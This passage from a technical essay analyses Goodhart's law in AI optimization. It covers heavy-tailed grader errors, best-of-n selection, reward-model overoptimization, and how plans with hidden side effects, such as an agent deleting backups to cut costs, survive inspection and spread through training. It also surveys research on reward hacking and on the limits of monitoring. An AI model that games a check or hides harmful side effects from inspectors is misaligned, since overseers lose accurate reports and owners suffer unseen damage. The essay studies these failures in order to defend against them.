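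Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about this. Both assume that the value V and the error X are independent and that V has a finite mean. Theorem 5 adds two conditions:

- X is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. For large x, the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely to exceed x as a single error is, because either of the two may be the huge one.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail. For some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

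Under these conditions, the expected value of plans that score at least t returns to the average V of all plans as t rises. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the selected plans are on average no worse than unselected ones. Their main concern is that a KL penalty in training does not prevent it.

Theorem 6 covers very light tails. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows and V has no upper limit, the expected value of plans that score above t grows without limit. Neither theorem covers the exponential error in the table, for which this ratio is always 1/e, about 0.37.

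*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap for best-of-n when values have an upper limit. As n grows, the expected value of the selected answer rises towards the maximum if errors are normal, levels off if they have exponential tails, and returns to the average if they have heavy tails. But the return can be very slow. In simulations with up to 512 samples, a very heavy tail had clearly reduced the value of the selected answer, while with a much milder heavy tail the value was still rising. A heavy-tailed error might therefore do no damage at any number of samples a developer would use.

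### Useless or harmful?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) ask in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* whether score and value stay correlated among the top-scoring options. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if this correlation goes to zero, so that further optimization is useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, so that further optimization does harm.

Which of the two occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between score and value. Suppose the overall correlation is 0.99. If value and discrepancy are both normal, the score remains a useful guide until someone selects roughly the top one in 50 billion. If the value is bounded and the discrepancy follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, that threshold rises to about half of all options. Selecting the top 1% safely would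 require a correlation of 0.99995.

The correlation becomes negative because when a power-law error exceeds a high level, the average excess is proportional to that level. A low-value plan needs a larger error to pass the bar, so on average it passes by a wider margin. Among accepted plans, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores.

The result can reverse when value is heavy-tailed. If value and discrepancy both follow power laws and value has the thicker tail, the correlation between score and value among the top options goes to 1. A search for rare breakthroughs might be like this, since a very high score is then more likely to come from a very valuable plan than from a large discrepancy.

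### Errors that depend on the value

Independence between value and error is a strong assumption, because it means that a bad plan is no more likely than a good one to receive an inflated score. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which, without independence, light tails don't ensure that expected value keeps growing as the bar rises. Value is standard normal. Error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for plans whose value lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all other plans. High scores then come almost entirely from plans in the middle band with large errors, because excellent plans are rarer than mediocre ones with large errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected value goes to 0 as the bar rises. It should go to 1, since the better plans in the band need slightly smaller errors, but in either case it stays bounded, whereas under the conditions of Theorem 6 it would grow without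 limit.

Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for normal errors whose spread depends on a plan's value. As the number of samples grows without limit, the value of the plan that best-of-n selects approaches the value at which the spread is largest. Strong selection therefore favours bad plans if their scores are the most erratic, as in Arbital's example of the ten actions, even though the errors have light tails.

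Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this happens for problems with right and wrong answers. Let right answers have a mean score of μ₁ and a standard deviation of σ₁, and let wrong answers have a lower mean μ₂ but a larger standard deviation σ₂. If both sets of scores are normal, best-of-n improves at first and then gets worse, with the turn at roughly

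n = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)).

If the means differ by one point, this gives about 7 samples when the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, and about 3,000 when they are 1 and 1.25. A small change in the grader's consistency can therefore determine whether the problem appears in practice. Yano and colleagues used reward models, which are learned graders, to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, a pattern that eventually leads to failure.

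El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a measure that is right on average at every value and has the same variance everywhere, but its error has a thicker tail the worse the outcome is. Maximizing this measure leads to infinitely bad outcomes. Checking that a grader is unbiased and equally accurate for good and bad plans would not reveal this danger, because it comes entirely from the grader's most extreme errors.

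Dependence between value and error is not always harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies the case where the two are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For high bars, the expected value of the accepted plans is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the bar. When both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0, this factor is one half, as before. The factor is negative only if c is below −a, but then score and value would also be negatively correlated among ordinary plans, and nobody who compared them would have considered the measure good.

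### What tails do reward models have?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal, except that Starling's rewards for random text were ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring text also found no useful heavy tail. It found text with higher rewards, but the chat model was so unlikely to produce this text that using it even 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would barely raise the average reward.

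These measurements are of the reward, not its error. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed reward strong evidence of a light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error could produce a light-tailed reward only if another heavy tail cancelled it out. They also note that earlier experiments found that optimizing against reward models eventually reduces quality, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. They explain this by saying that the errors are not independent, because text with a large error may have features that people dislike.

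Later work has made the finding less certain but has not overturned it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that common open-source reward models often appear approximately light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts, so its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric model of the tail nor tested whether their estimates were stable. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found tails ranging from light to heavy across 500 prompts. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because they scale rewards to between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy if many answers score close to the maximum.

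Dependent errors can do harm whatever the tail of the reward looks like, so it is more informative to check how good the top-scoring answers are. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than the average answer. All six were in the one coding task. The failures seem to be uncommon and concentrated in coding, though AI agents do a lot of coding.

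A test like this can't rule out failures at even higher scores. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores changes the expected result of best-of-n by at most the full range of values times the chance that at least one of the n answers falls in that fraction. If δ is one in 10,000, this chance is 0.3% at n = 32, but it grows with n, as did the chance of drawing the rare plan that deleted the backups.

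### What kind of tail does a side effect have?

None of these papers models side effects separately, so their results need some care to apply here. Suppose that a plan's score is B + A, where B comes from doing the task well and A from side effects that help the score. Each unit of A also causes the owner an unmeasured loss of k, so the plan's true value is B − kA. If A and B are independent and standard normal, each makes up half of the score on average. A plan with score s then has an expected true value of (1 − k)s/2.

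Light tails therefore ensure only that B keeps rising. The side effects rise just as fast, and if k is greater than 1, they harm the owner more than the better work helps. This doesn't contradict Theorem 6, because the gap between score and true value, (1 + k)A, is not independent of the true value.

Many side effects can add only a limited amount to a plan's score. Deleting the backups can save the company no more than the $3,000 a month they cost. Suppose that legitimate changes save between $0 and $9,000 a month, with all amounts equally likely, and that 1% of plans also delete the backups. Only plans that delete the backups can save more than $9,000, and one plan in 300 does. The best of 10 plans is one of these about 3% of the time, and the best of 1,000 is one about 96% of the time. The limit keeps the side effect from replacing the useful work, since the winning plan also makes nearly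 all of the legitimate savings, but strong selection still favours plans that delete the backups.

A side effect can make a heavy-tailed contribution to a score only if it can raise the score by enormous amounts. Trading profits are a plausible case, since a trading agent could earn an extraordinary profit by taking a risk that its owner would never accept. Kwa and colleagues mention that financial returns are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback loops are another source. They simulate a site whose recommendations gradually change what a user wants, and an evaluation that gives the user's original taste ten times too much weight. Across 100,000 versions of the recommendation algorithm, the measured and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi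 and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems.

Heavy and bounded contributions would probably lead to different kinds of failure. With a heavy tail, the task is done badly, because the winning plan's score comes from something other than good work. This resembles a false pass, and the owner may notice that the result is useless. With a bounded contribution, the result is excellent in every way the check measures, so the owner has no obvious reason to look further. The theorems about heavy tails may therefore be less relevant to hidden side effects than the ordinary case in which value and side effects rise together.

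### Pass/fail checks

A pass/fail check gives a score of 0 or 1, so it cannot contain a huge error. But the check often depends on a continuous number, such as the server bill, and the plan passes if this number reaches a threshold. Theorems 5 and 6 then apply directly, because they describe what happens to accepted plans as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this could model an agent that picks at random among acceptable plans. Trying more plans against the same threshold does not push such an agent further into the tail, whereas best-of-n on the underlying number does.

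This benefit comes from treating all passing plans as equal, not from limiting the range of scores. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the plans, as Gui and colleagues point out, so squeezing every score into the range from 0 to 1 does not change which plan is chosen if their order stays the same. Rounding the scores to pass or fail does change the outcome, because it creates ties.

Other checks give only a pass or a fail, such as whether a program runs. These checks favour a side effect to the extent that it improves a plan's chance of passing. Suppose that 1% of an agent's plans switch off a security control, and that half of these plans pass. If 40% of the other plans also pass, only about 1.2% of the accepted plans will have switched off the control. If the task is so hard that only one in 1,000 of the other plans passes, the share will be about 83%. But if switching off the control doesn't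 help a plan pass, the share stays at 1%, however hard the task is.

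## Why would the side effects hardest to detect become the most likely?

A plan that switches off a security control can make up most of the accepted plans when the task is hard and the control stands in the way. That calculation left out inspection. In practice, people read an agent's code, look through its logs or run further tests before they accept its work, and they catch some kinds of damage far more reliably than others. The central claim about hidden side effects concerns what gets through both filters. It comes in three versions:

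- *Survivorship*: among the side effects that get through inspection, most are hard to detect.
- *Growing share*: as optimization pressure rises, plans with hidden side effects make up a growing share of all accepted plans.
- *Severity*: the side effects that get through are also the most harmful ones.

Side effects that are hard to detect will be the most common kind left after inspection if the inspection catches other kinds more often and enough of the hard-to-detect kind were present to begin with. For their share to grow as selection gets stronger, side effects must also help plans succeed. Concluding that the remaining side effects tend to be severe requires a further assumption, that more harmful side effects are either better concealed or more helpful to the plan.

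### A worked example

Suppose a system produces 100,000 plans, of which 90,000 are clean, 9,000 have a visible side effect and 1,000 have a hidden one. Inspectors catch 99% of the visible side effects and 5% of the hidden ones, and they never reject a clean plan. At a lenient bar, 1% of the clean plans and 5% of those with side effects pass the success check. At a strict bar, these rates fall to 0.01% and 0.5%. The table shows the average number of plans left after both the inspection and the success check.

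| Filters | Clean | Visible | Hidden | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Inspection only | 90,000 | 90 | 950 | 1% |
| Lenient bar and inspection | 900 | 4.5 | 47.5 | 5% |
| Strict bar and inspection | 9 | 0.45 | 4.75 | 33% |
| Strict bar and inspection, if side effects don't help | 9 | 0.009 | 0.095 | 1% |

After inspection, hidden side effects outnumber visible ones by more than ten to one in every row, even with no success check. Their share of accepted plans rises only when side effects help plans pass the check. If all plans are equally likely to pass, the share stays near 1% however strict the check is.

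*Odds Law* (2026), a theory of how to build reliable systems from unreliable AI components, uses the rule that a check multiplies the odds of one kind of answer against another by the ratio of their acceptance rates. Here the odds of a plan with a hidden side effect against a clean plan start at 1 to 90. The lenient bar multiplies these odds by 5 and inspection multiplies them by 0.95, which gives about 1 to 19. With the strict bar, the factor of 5 becomes 50, and the odds rise to about 1 to 2.

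The strict bar lets through fewer hidden side effects in total, 4.75 instead of 47.5, because it accepts fewer plans of every kind. But a company usually needs a certain amount of finished work. To get 100 accepted plans at the lenient bar, it must generate about 10,500 plans, and about 5 hidden side effects get through. At the strict bar, it must generate about 700,000, and about 33 get through.

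### Inspection without optimization

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) studies which wrong answers survive several checks by an AI verifier. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing one check, so it survives j checks with probability αʲ. As j increases, wrong answers with a high α make up a larger share of the survivors.

In Han's main example, half the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer passes a check 30% of the time on average. The verdicts of two checks on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Han's formula implies that a wrong answer that has passed one check passes the next 51% of the time, and one that has passed five passes the sixth 78% of the time. After ten checks, 1.8% of accepted answers are still wrong. If the checks made independent mistakes, the figure would be 0.0006%.

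Some errors may be invisible to a given kind of check. If the verifier never catches 10% of the wrong answers, about one accepted answer in eleven is still wrong after any number of checks. Extra checks can do harm if they also reject correct answers. In another of Han's examples, the share of accepted answers that are correct peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty, because few correct answers pass almost every time. Han validated the method only on synthetic data, but the advice to use a different kind of check instead of repeating the same one is sensible. In the server case, trying once to restore a backup would reveal more than reading the agent's log ten times would.

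Survivorship alone is no reason for alarm, because repeated inspection can make a company slightly safer even as it raises the share of remaining side effects that are hidden. Suppose the company in the worked example repeats its inspection at the lenient bar, with the same catch rates as before for every plan. The number of hidden side effects falls from 47.5 to 45.1, while their ratio to visible ones rises from about 11 to 1 to about 1,000 to 1.

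Errors can also become harder to detect just because the system is more capable. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared how well language models check answers from weaker and stronger models. In three domains, nearly all verifiers rejected a much smaller share of the stronger models' wrong answers. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong models carried an early mistake through a consistent, well-structured solution. Whether more errors get through also depends on how many the stronger model makes. If wrong answers fall from 20% to 10% of the total and the catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, accepted errors rise from 4% to 5% of all answers. If the catch rate fell only to 70%, accepted errors would drop to 3%.

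### When does the hidden share rise?

In the worked example, side effects make a plan 5 times as likely to pass the lenient bar and 50 times as likely to pass the strict one. If the ratio had stayed at 5, the hidden share would have stayed at 5%. The hidden share therefore keeps rising with the bar only if side effects help more as success becomes harder. It would reach one half at a ratio of about 105 and could never exceed 91%, because the other 9% of side effects are visible.

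Whether the ratio rises depends on how the scores of clean plans are distributed. Suppose that every side effect adds the same fixed amount to a plan's score, just enough to raise the pass rate from 1% to 5% at the lenient bar. The table shows the result at the strict bar, which one clean plan in 10,000 passes. The power law is the one used earlier for errors, in which a score exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)³.

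| Scores of clean plans | Advantage of side effects at the strict bar | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 times | 11% |
| Exponential | 5 times | 5% |
| Power law | 1.3 times | 1.4% |

With normal scores, each further point is harder to gain legitimately than the last, so the fixed bonus matters more as the bar rises. With power-law scores, the best clean plans are so far ahead of the rest that the bonus hardly matters, and a higher bar lowers the hidden share. A fixed bonus on normal scores isn't enough to raise that share to 33%. It could rise that far if legitimate improvements run out, as they did when legitimate savings on the servers stopped at $9,000 a month, or if more ambitious plans gain more from their side effects.

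Wahi (2026) explains in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a grader that adds the same constant to every score is wrong about every plan but still ranks them correctly, so selection does no harm. Errors matter when they are tied to the behaviour that optimization favours. Wahi also argues that a system's KL divergence from its base distribution doesn't determine how badly it exploits a grader, because a small change can be enough if the exploit is close to the base distribution. In one production system, a revised prompt that used an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the rate at which the judge approved the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

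This can happen even if the system does not intend to hide anything. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* points out that actions can have effects that the goal does not require, or that the planner's model of the world does not contain. Search can favour a harmful action only if the planner predicts its benefit, but the planner does not have to predict the harm. For example, a planner that models only the bill and the uptime will find that deleting the backups saves money, without representing the lost ability to recover. An overseer who reads the planner's reasoning would then find no mention of damage, and would have to work out the consequences independently.

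### When the system learns from inspection

If the developer also trains the system on the plans that remain after inspection, those plans determine what it produces next. In a simple model, the bar stays at its lenient setting, and in each round the system learns to produce each kind of plan in proportion to its share of the accepted plans. Each round then multiplies the frequency of plans with hidden side effects, relative to clean plans, by 5 × 0.95 = 4.75, and that of plans with visible side effects by 5 × 0.01 = 0.05.

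| Rounds of training | Clean | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 94.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.02% | 20% |
| 3 | 46% | under 0.001% | 54% |

A side effect that makes a plan L times as likely to pass the success check, and that inspectors catch with probability d, gains ground on clean plans if

L · (1 − d) > 1.

A visible side effect spreads only if it makes success more than 100 times as likely, whereas a hidden one needs to make success only about 5% more likely. Among side effects that help equally, those with the lowest d spread fastest, so in this sense the hardest to detect do become the most likely. If side effects do not help at all (L = 1), even an inspection that catches 5% of them slowly makes them rarer.

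Without inspection, three rounds of training would leave 7% of plans clean, 84% with visible side effects and 9% with hidden ones. With inspection, 46% are clean and 54% have hidden side effects. Hidden side effects become more common because training no longer reinforces the visible ones, which would otherwise have displaced them. This matches MIRI's warning that training against a detector produces some real improvement and some better-hidden problems.

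In the model, the system learns about each kind of plan separately. A real system might instead generalize across kinds. The rejected plans might teach it to avoid damage, or the accepted ones might teach it to take risks.

### Are the survivors also the worst?

Selection makes the surviving side effects more severe only if severe ones survive more often than mild ones. If s is the severity of a hidden side effect and w is the chance that its plan passes both the check and the inspection, the average severity of the survivors is

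average of s + (covariance of s and w) / (average of w).

If s and w are unrelated, the surviving side effects are as severe on average as those in the base distribution. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 hidden side effects are minor and 100 are severe, and inspectors catch 5% of the minor ones.

| Severe side effects, compared with minor ones | Severe share of survivors |
|---|---|
| Help as much and are as hard to detect | 10% |
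| Help as much, but inspectors catch half of them | 6% |
| Pass the check ten times as often and are as hard to detect | 53% |
| Pass the check ten times as often, but inspectors catch half of them | 37% |

Severity and gain are plausibly linked, because a plan that changes more can achieve more and also disturb more. For example, deleting every backup saves more money than deleting only the oldest ones. The earlier model assumed such a link, since each unit of help caused the owner a fixed loss k. Concealment can also make harm worse over time, since a data leak unnoticed for a year exposes more than one found within a day.

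On the other hand, severe damage is often conspicuous, and sensible inspectors look for it first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes shows that the machine will accept terrible side effects for a tiny gain, but not that it prefers them to mild ones. Similarly, MIRI's argument that some damage will always escape inspection doesn't imply that severe harms escape more often than minor ones. The severity version of the claim is the least secure of the three and has to be argued case by case.

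### Correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses how false passes spread when training adjusts a model's parameters instead of copying accepted plans. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model with an automatic check that gives a reward of 1 to an accepted answer and 0 to a rejected one. The analysis sorts answers into correct answers (G), wrong answers that the check accepts (H, which the paper calls "hacks") and rejected answers (N). It assumes that the check never changes and never rejects a correct answer.

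Let p be the probability that the model gives an accepted answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward equals p, so it doesn't depend on q. Training follows a gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises the reward fastest, so p never falls, but q can rise, fall or stay the same.

For each group, let s be the vector that records how a small change in each parameter would alter the logarithm of the group's probability. Moya and colleagues prove that, as long as all three groups have positive probability, the wrong share q grows if and only if

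(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

They call the first term *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. For instance, a coding model that learns to attend closely to the examples in its task may become more likely to write correct programs, but even more likely to write programs that handle only those examples. Leakage is negative if learning to solve the task shifts the model away from wrongly accepted answers.

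The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative. Wrongly accepted answers earn rewards too, so they pull training in their own direction, and more strongly as their share grows. This creates a feedback loop, but sufficiently negative leakage outweighs it. The vectors also change as the model learns, so growth at one moment does not guarantee growth later.

In the paper's smallest example, the model chooses among three answers, one from each group, and each answer has its own parameter. The false pass earns the same reward as the correct answer, but it gains on the correct answer only if it is already the more common of the two. A rare false pass would die out. Moya and colleagues do not claim that neural networks generally behave this way.

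A different special case connects the formula with the worked example. In this case, one parameter controls how often the system uses a certain hidden side effect, G now stands for accepted clean plans, and H stands for accepted plans with the side effect. Hack bias then equals the share of accepted plans that have the side effect, and leakage equals minus the share of *rejected* plans that have it. The side effect spreads exactly when it is more common among accepted plans than among rejected ones, that is, when it helps plans pass. At the lenient bar, leaving out plans with visible side effects, 5% of accepted plans and 1.1% of rejected plans have the hidden side effect, so training would make it more common.

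Performance can improve even as q grows. If acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while the wrong share rises from 10% to 30%, correct answers rise from 45% to 56%. If the wrong share rises to 50% instead, correct answers fall to 40%. Moya and colleagues prove that correctness falls when the loss from the growing wrong share exceeds the gain from rising acceptance.

### A case without growth

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) looked for such growth in a preregistered experiment. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, on 250 short Python tasks. One version of the training rewarded programs that passed the tasks' original tests, about three per task. The other used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. The versions were otherwise identical, and each ran five times for 400 steps.

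Under the original tests, the share of wrongly accepted programs was at its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow. It stayed flat in a second model family and declined in a third. It also did not grow when training continued to twice the length. Some of the "wrong" programs only exposed disagreements between the two sets of tests, but a review of all 2,821 cases in the first family confirmed that about 48% were genuinely wrong. The models had already produced the same wrong outputs before training.

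This fits the condition for the growing share. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts that failed on inputs the tests left out, and that failure did not help them pass. In Moya and colleagues' terms, either negative leakage cancelled the hack bias, or right and wrong programs were so similar that training made both more likely. The result covers small models, short tasks and brief training, and Zhang does not claim it holds beyond them.

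### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, find false passes by studying the training data if the check is the only source of information about correctness. The result holds even if the developer can see every prompt, answer, verdict, parameter and gradient.

The proof compares two possible worlds, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some accepted answers are wrong. Both training runs start from the same model and use the same random choices, so they produce the same first answer, which gets the same result from the check and leads to the same update. The same is true of every later step, so the two records are identical. An alarm that relies only on the record must therefore go off in both worlds or in neither, and its detection rate in the second world equals its false-alarm rate in the first.

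Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not reveal which ones. Swapping the correct and wrong labels on the accepted answers would leave the record unchanged, so a monitor using only the record will be wrong about a particular answer at least half the time under one of the two labellings. No correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer false passes without losing correct answers, because an update that achieves this under one labelling does the reverse under the other. This also applies to a KL penalty, which limits how far the model moves but contains no information about which accepted answers are wrong.

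These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible pattern of correctness, however strange, but they don't show that monitoring fails in practice. A programmer knows that code which only lists the expected outputs doesn't solve the task, and this knowledge excludes many of the patterns in the proof. The narrower practical lesson is that more verdicts from the same check cannot reveal what it misses.

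### Audits with true labels

An audit, in this theory, reveals whether a particular accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use such labels in a method called projected audit correction. At each step, the method does three things:

1. It finds the direction in parameter space that would most increase the probability of the audited false passes.
2. It removes any part of that direction that would change the overall acceptance rate.
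3. It moves the parameters the opposite way, in addition to the usual training update.

The correction does not change how fast acceptance grows at that moment. Since accepted answers are either correct or false passes, whatever the correction takes from false passes goes to correct answers. If the audits cover all false passes and the correction outweighs the reward's push toward them, false passes become rarer and correct answers more common.

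The paper also bounds the wrong share over time. Let λ be the strength of the correction, κ a lower limit on how effectively it works throughout training, and D an upper limit on the pressure from the reward towards false passes. Then

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + (D / 4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt)).

The initial wrong share fades, but constant pressure can sustain a wrong share of up to D/(4λκ). With D = 0.4 and λκ = 2, this limit is 5%, and doubling the strength of the correction halves it. The limit applies only if its assumptions hold, and κ is not guaranteed to stay above zero as the model changes.

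The developer doesn't need to audit every answer if the audited ones are chosen at random. If one accepted answer in four is audited, each false pass found counts four times, and the estimated direction is right on average. In a small language-model experiment, audits at this rate were enough to reverse the growth of false passes. Rarer audits give noisier estimates, so an individual correction may point the wrong way. Zhang's results suggest an easy way to decide which tasks to audit. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the base model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of reward that wrongly accepted programs later received on each task.

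An audit that consistently misses some kinds of false pass is more dangerous than one that is only infrequent. The method moves probability from the false passes that auditors recognize to all other accepted answers, including the false passes they miss. The missed ones may become more or less likely, depending on how the model generalizes. The proofs assume that audits reveal the truth, so they do not cover this case, which is the main worry about hidden failures.

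### From false passes to side effects

The theory is about answers that fail the task, whereas a plan with a side effect achieves it. The growth condition applies in both cases because it requires only that the check reward two groups of accepted plans equally, so "correct" can mean "achieves the task without a side effect". The impossibility proofs also apply to side effects, since a record of bills and uptime would be the same whether or not the company needed its backups.

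However, some of the assumptions become harder to defend, such as the assumption that the check accepts every clean plan that achieves the task. A company that demands savings of $10,000 a month would reject a clean plan that saves $9,000, although the owner might have been glad to have it. Moya and colleagues note that if the check makes such mistakes, the growth condition still holds among accepted answers, but the guarantee for audit correction needs a further assumption.

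The labels must also be fixed and have only two values. Side effects vary in severity, so if a deleted log file and a deleted database get the same label, the labels can't show whether the side effects that survive selection are the worst ones. To represent inspection, the reward must depend on passing both the success check and the inspection. Group H then consists mostly of hidden side effects, if the inspectors' verdicts are consistent enough to treat as part of a fixed check.

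The most demanding assumption is that somebody can supply true labels. A reviewer auditing a false pass needs to know the task and test whether the answer achieves it. Certifying that a plan has no side effects also requires knowing everything else the owner cares about and how the plan affected it. Audit correction would work against the plan that deleted the backups if the auditors tried to restore one. If they only reread the bill and the logs, they would label the plan as correct, and the correction could make it more common.

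## Do hidden failures increase as pressure increases?

If the argument is right, the share of accepted plans with a fault that the success check missed should rise as selection on that check gets stronger. To test this, an experimenter has to raise the selection pressure while keeping everything else the same. The experimenter also needs a better measure of the outcome than the check, and must not use it to select plans.

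Most experiments of this kind measure false passes or overall quality, not side effects. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that has to replace a leaked access key. If the agent fakes the test that should confirm the replacement, that is a false pass. Replacing the key but opening other services' secrets along the way is a side effect, which no test of the final state can detect. The paper proposes a separate check for every requirement, including those about the method, using records that the agent cannot write. Counting side effects requires evidence of this kind, whereas a better answer key is enough to count false passes.

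### Optimizing against a learned grader

Researchers had often seen quality fall under strong optimization, but nobody had measured the decline carefully, because that takes a great many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller reward models, the proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

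The gold score first rose and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Two simple curves fit the gold score well:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model. The constant α describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. Both can depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it.

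Under the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning curve, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The table shows the best-of-n curve for made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
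|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

With these values, the gain is largest at about 147 samples. Taking seven times as many loses only 5% of that gain, and taking 400 times as many loses about a third. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve when they had results for at most 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

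The amount of optimization that does harm depends on the grader. Larger proxies and proxies with more training data led to higher gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model being optimized had little effect on that amount. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

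KL divergence is also a flawed way to compare pressure between the two methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n, both before and after the gold score peaked. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in that comparison. Adding a KL penalty to the reward had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

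If quality and error were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would never fall, so some of the proxy's errors must depend on quality or have heavier tails.

A gold score is a single number for a whole answer, so it can't distinguish an answer that fails the request from one that meets it but also does something unwelcome. The score also comes from a model rather than a person. That model and the proxies are all versions of GPT-3, so any blind spots they share would not appear as a decline in the gold score, and the true peak could come earlier than the measured one.

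### Later measurements

The same rise and fall occurs with direct alignment methods, which train a language model on people's comparisons of answers without first building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this pattern using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The curve from reinforcement learning fit the results with half the typical error of a quadratic. The paper also corrected for the known tendency of such training to produce longer answers, but the correction did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

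Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the law. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It held across model sizes and noise levels, both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights answers by their scores. A developer could in principle use such a law to work out how much optimization a given amount of data will support. But fitting the law requires some gold scores, which are missing when the damage is hidden.

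Raising the pressure slowly and stopping when quality levels off, as these smooth curves suggest, may not be safe, because quality can also drop suddenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four reinforcement learning environments whose rewards left out or distorted part of the true goal. They varied the agents' capability in four ways: model size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases, the agents' behaviour changed in kind at a certain level of capability, and the true reward dropped sharply. Results from just below such a threshold give little indication of how agents will behave above it.

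Only one of the four, the length of training, is optimization pressure in the strict sense. The other three change what the agent can find under the same pressure. The results for these three differ from those of Gao and colleagues, whose larger language model did not overoptimize more than the smaller one, but the findings are compatible. Gao and colleagues varied the size of a model that wrote answers to short prompts, while an agent that acts more precisely can carry out strategies that a less precise one can't.

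The average over many tasks can also decline gradually even if each task changes suddenly. The outcome on one task may flip from good to bad when the sample becomes large enough to contain a rare harmful plan, and the average will smooth out these flips if they happen at different sample sizes. Pan and colleagues also tracked overall true reward, so their results do not separate side effects from false passes either.

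### False passes that take over

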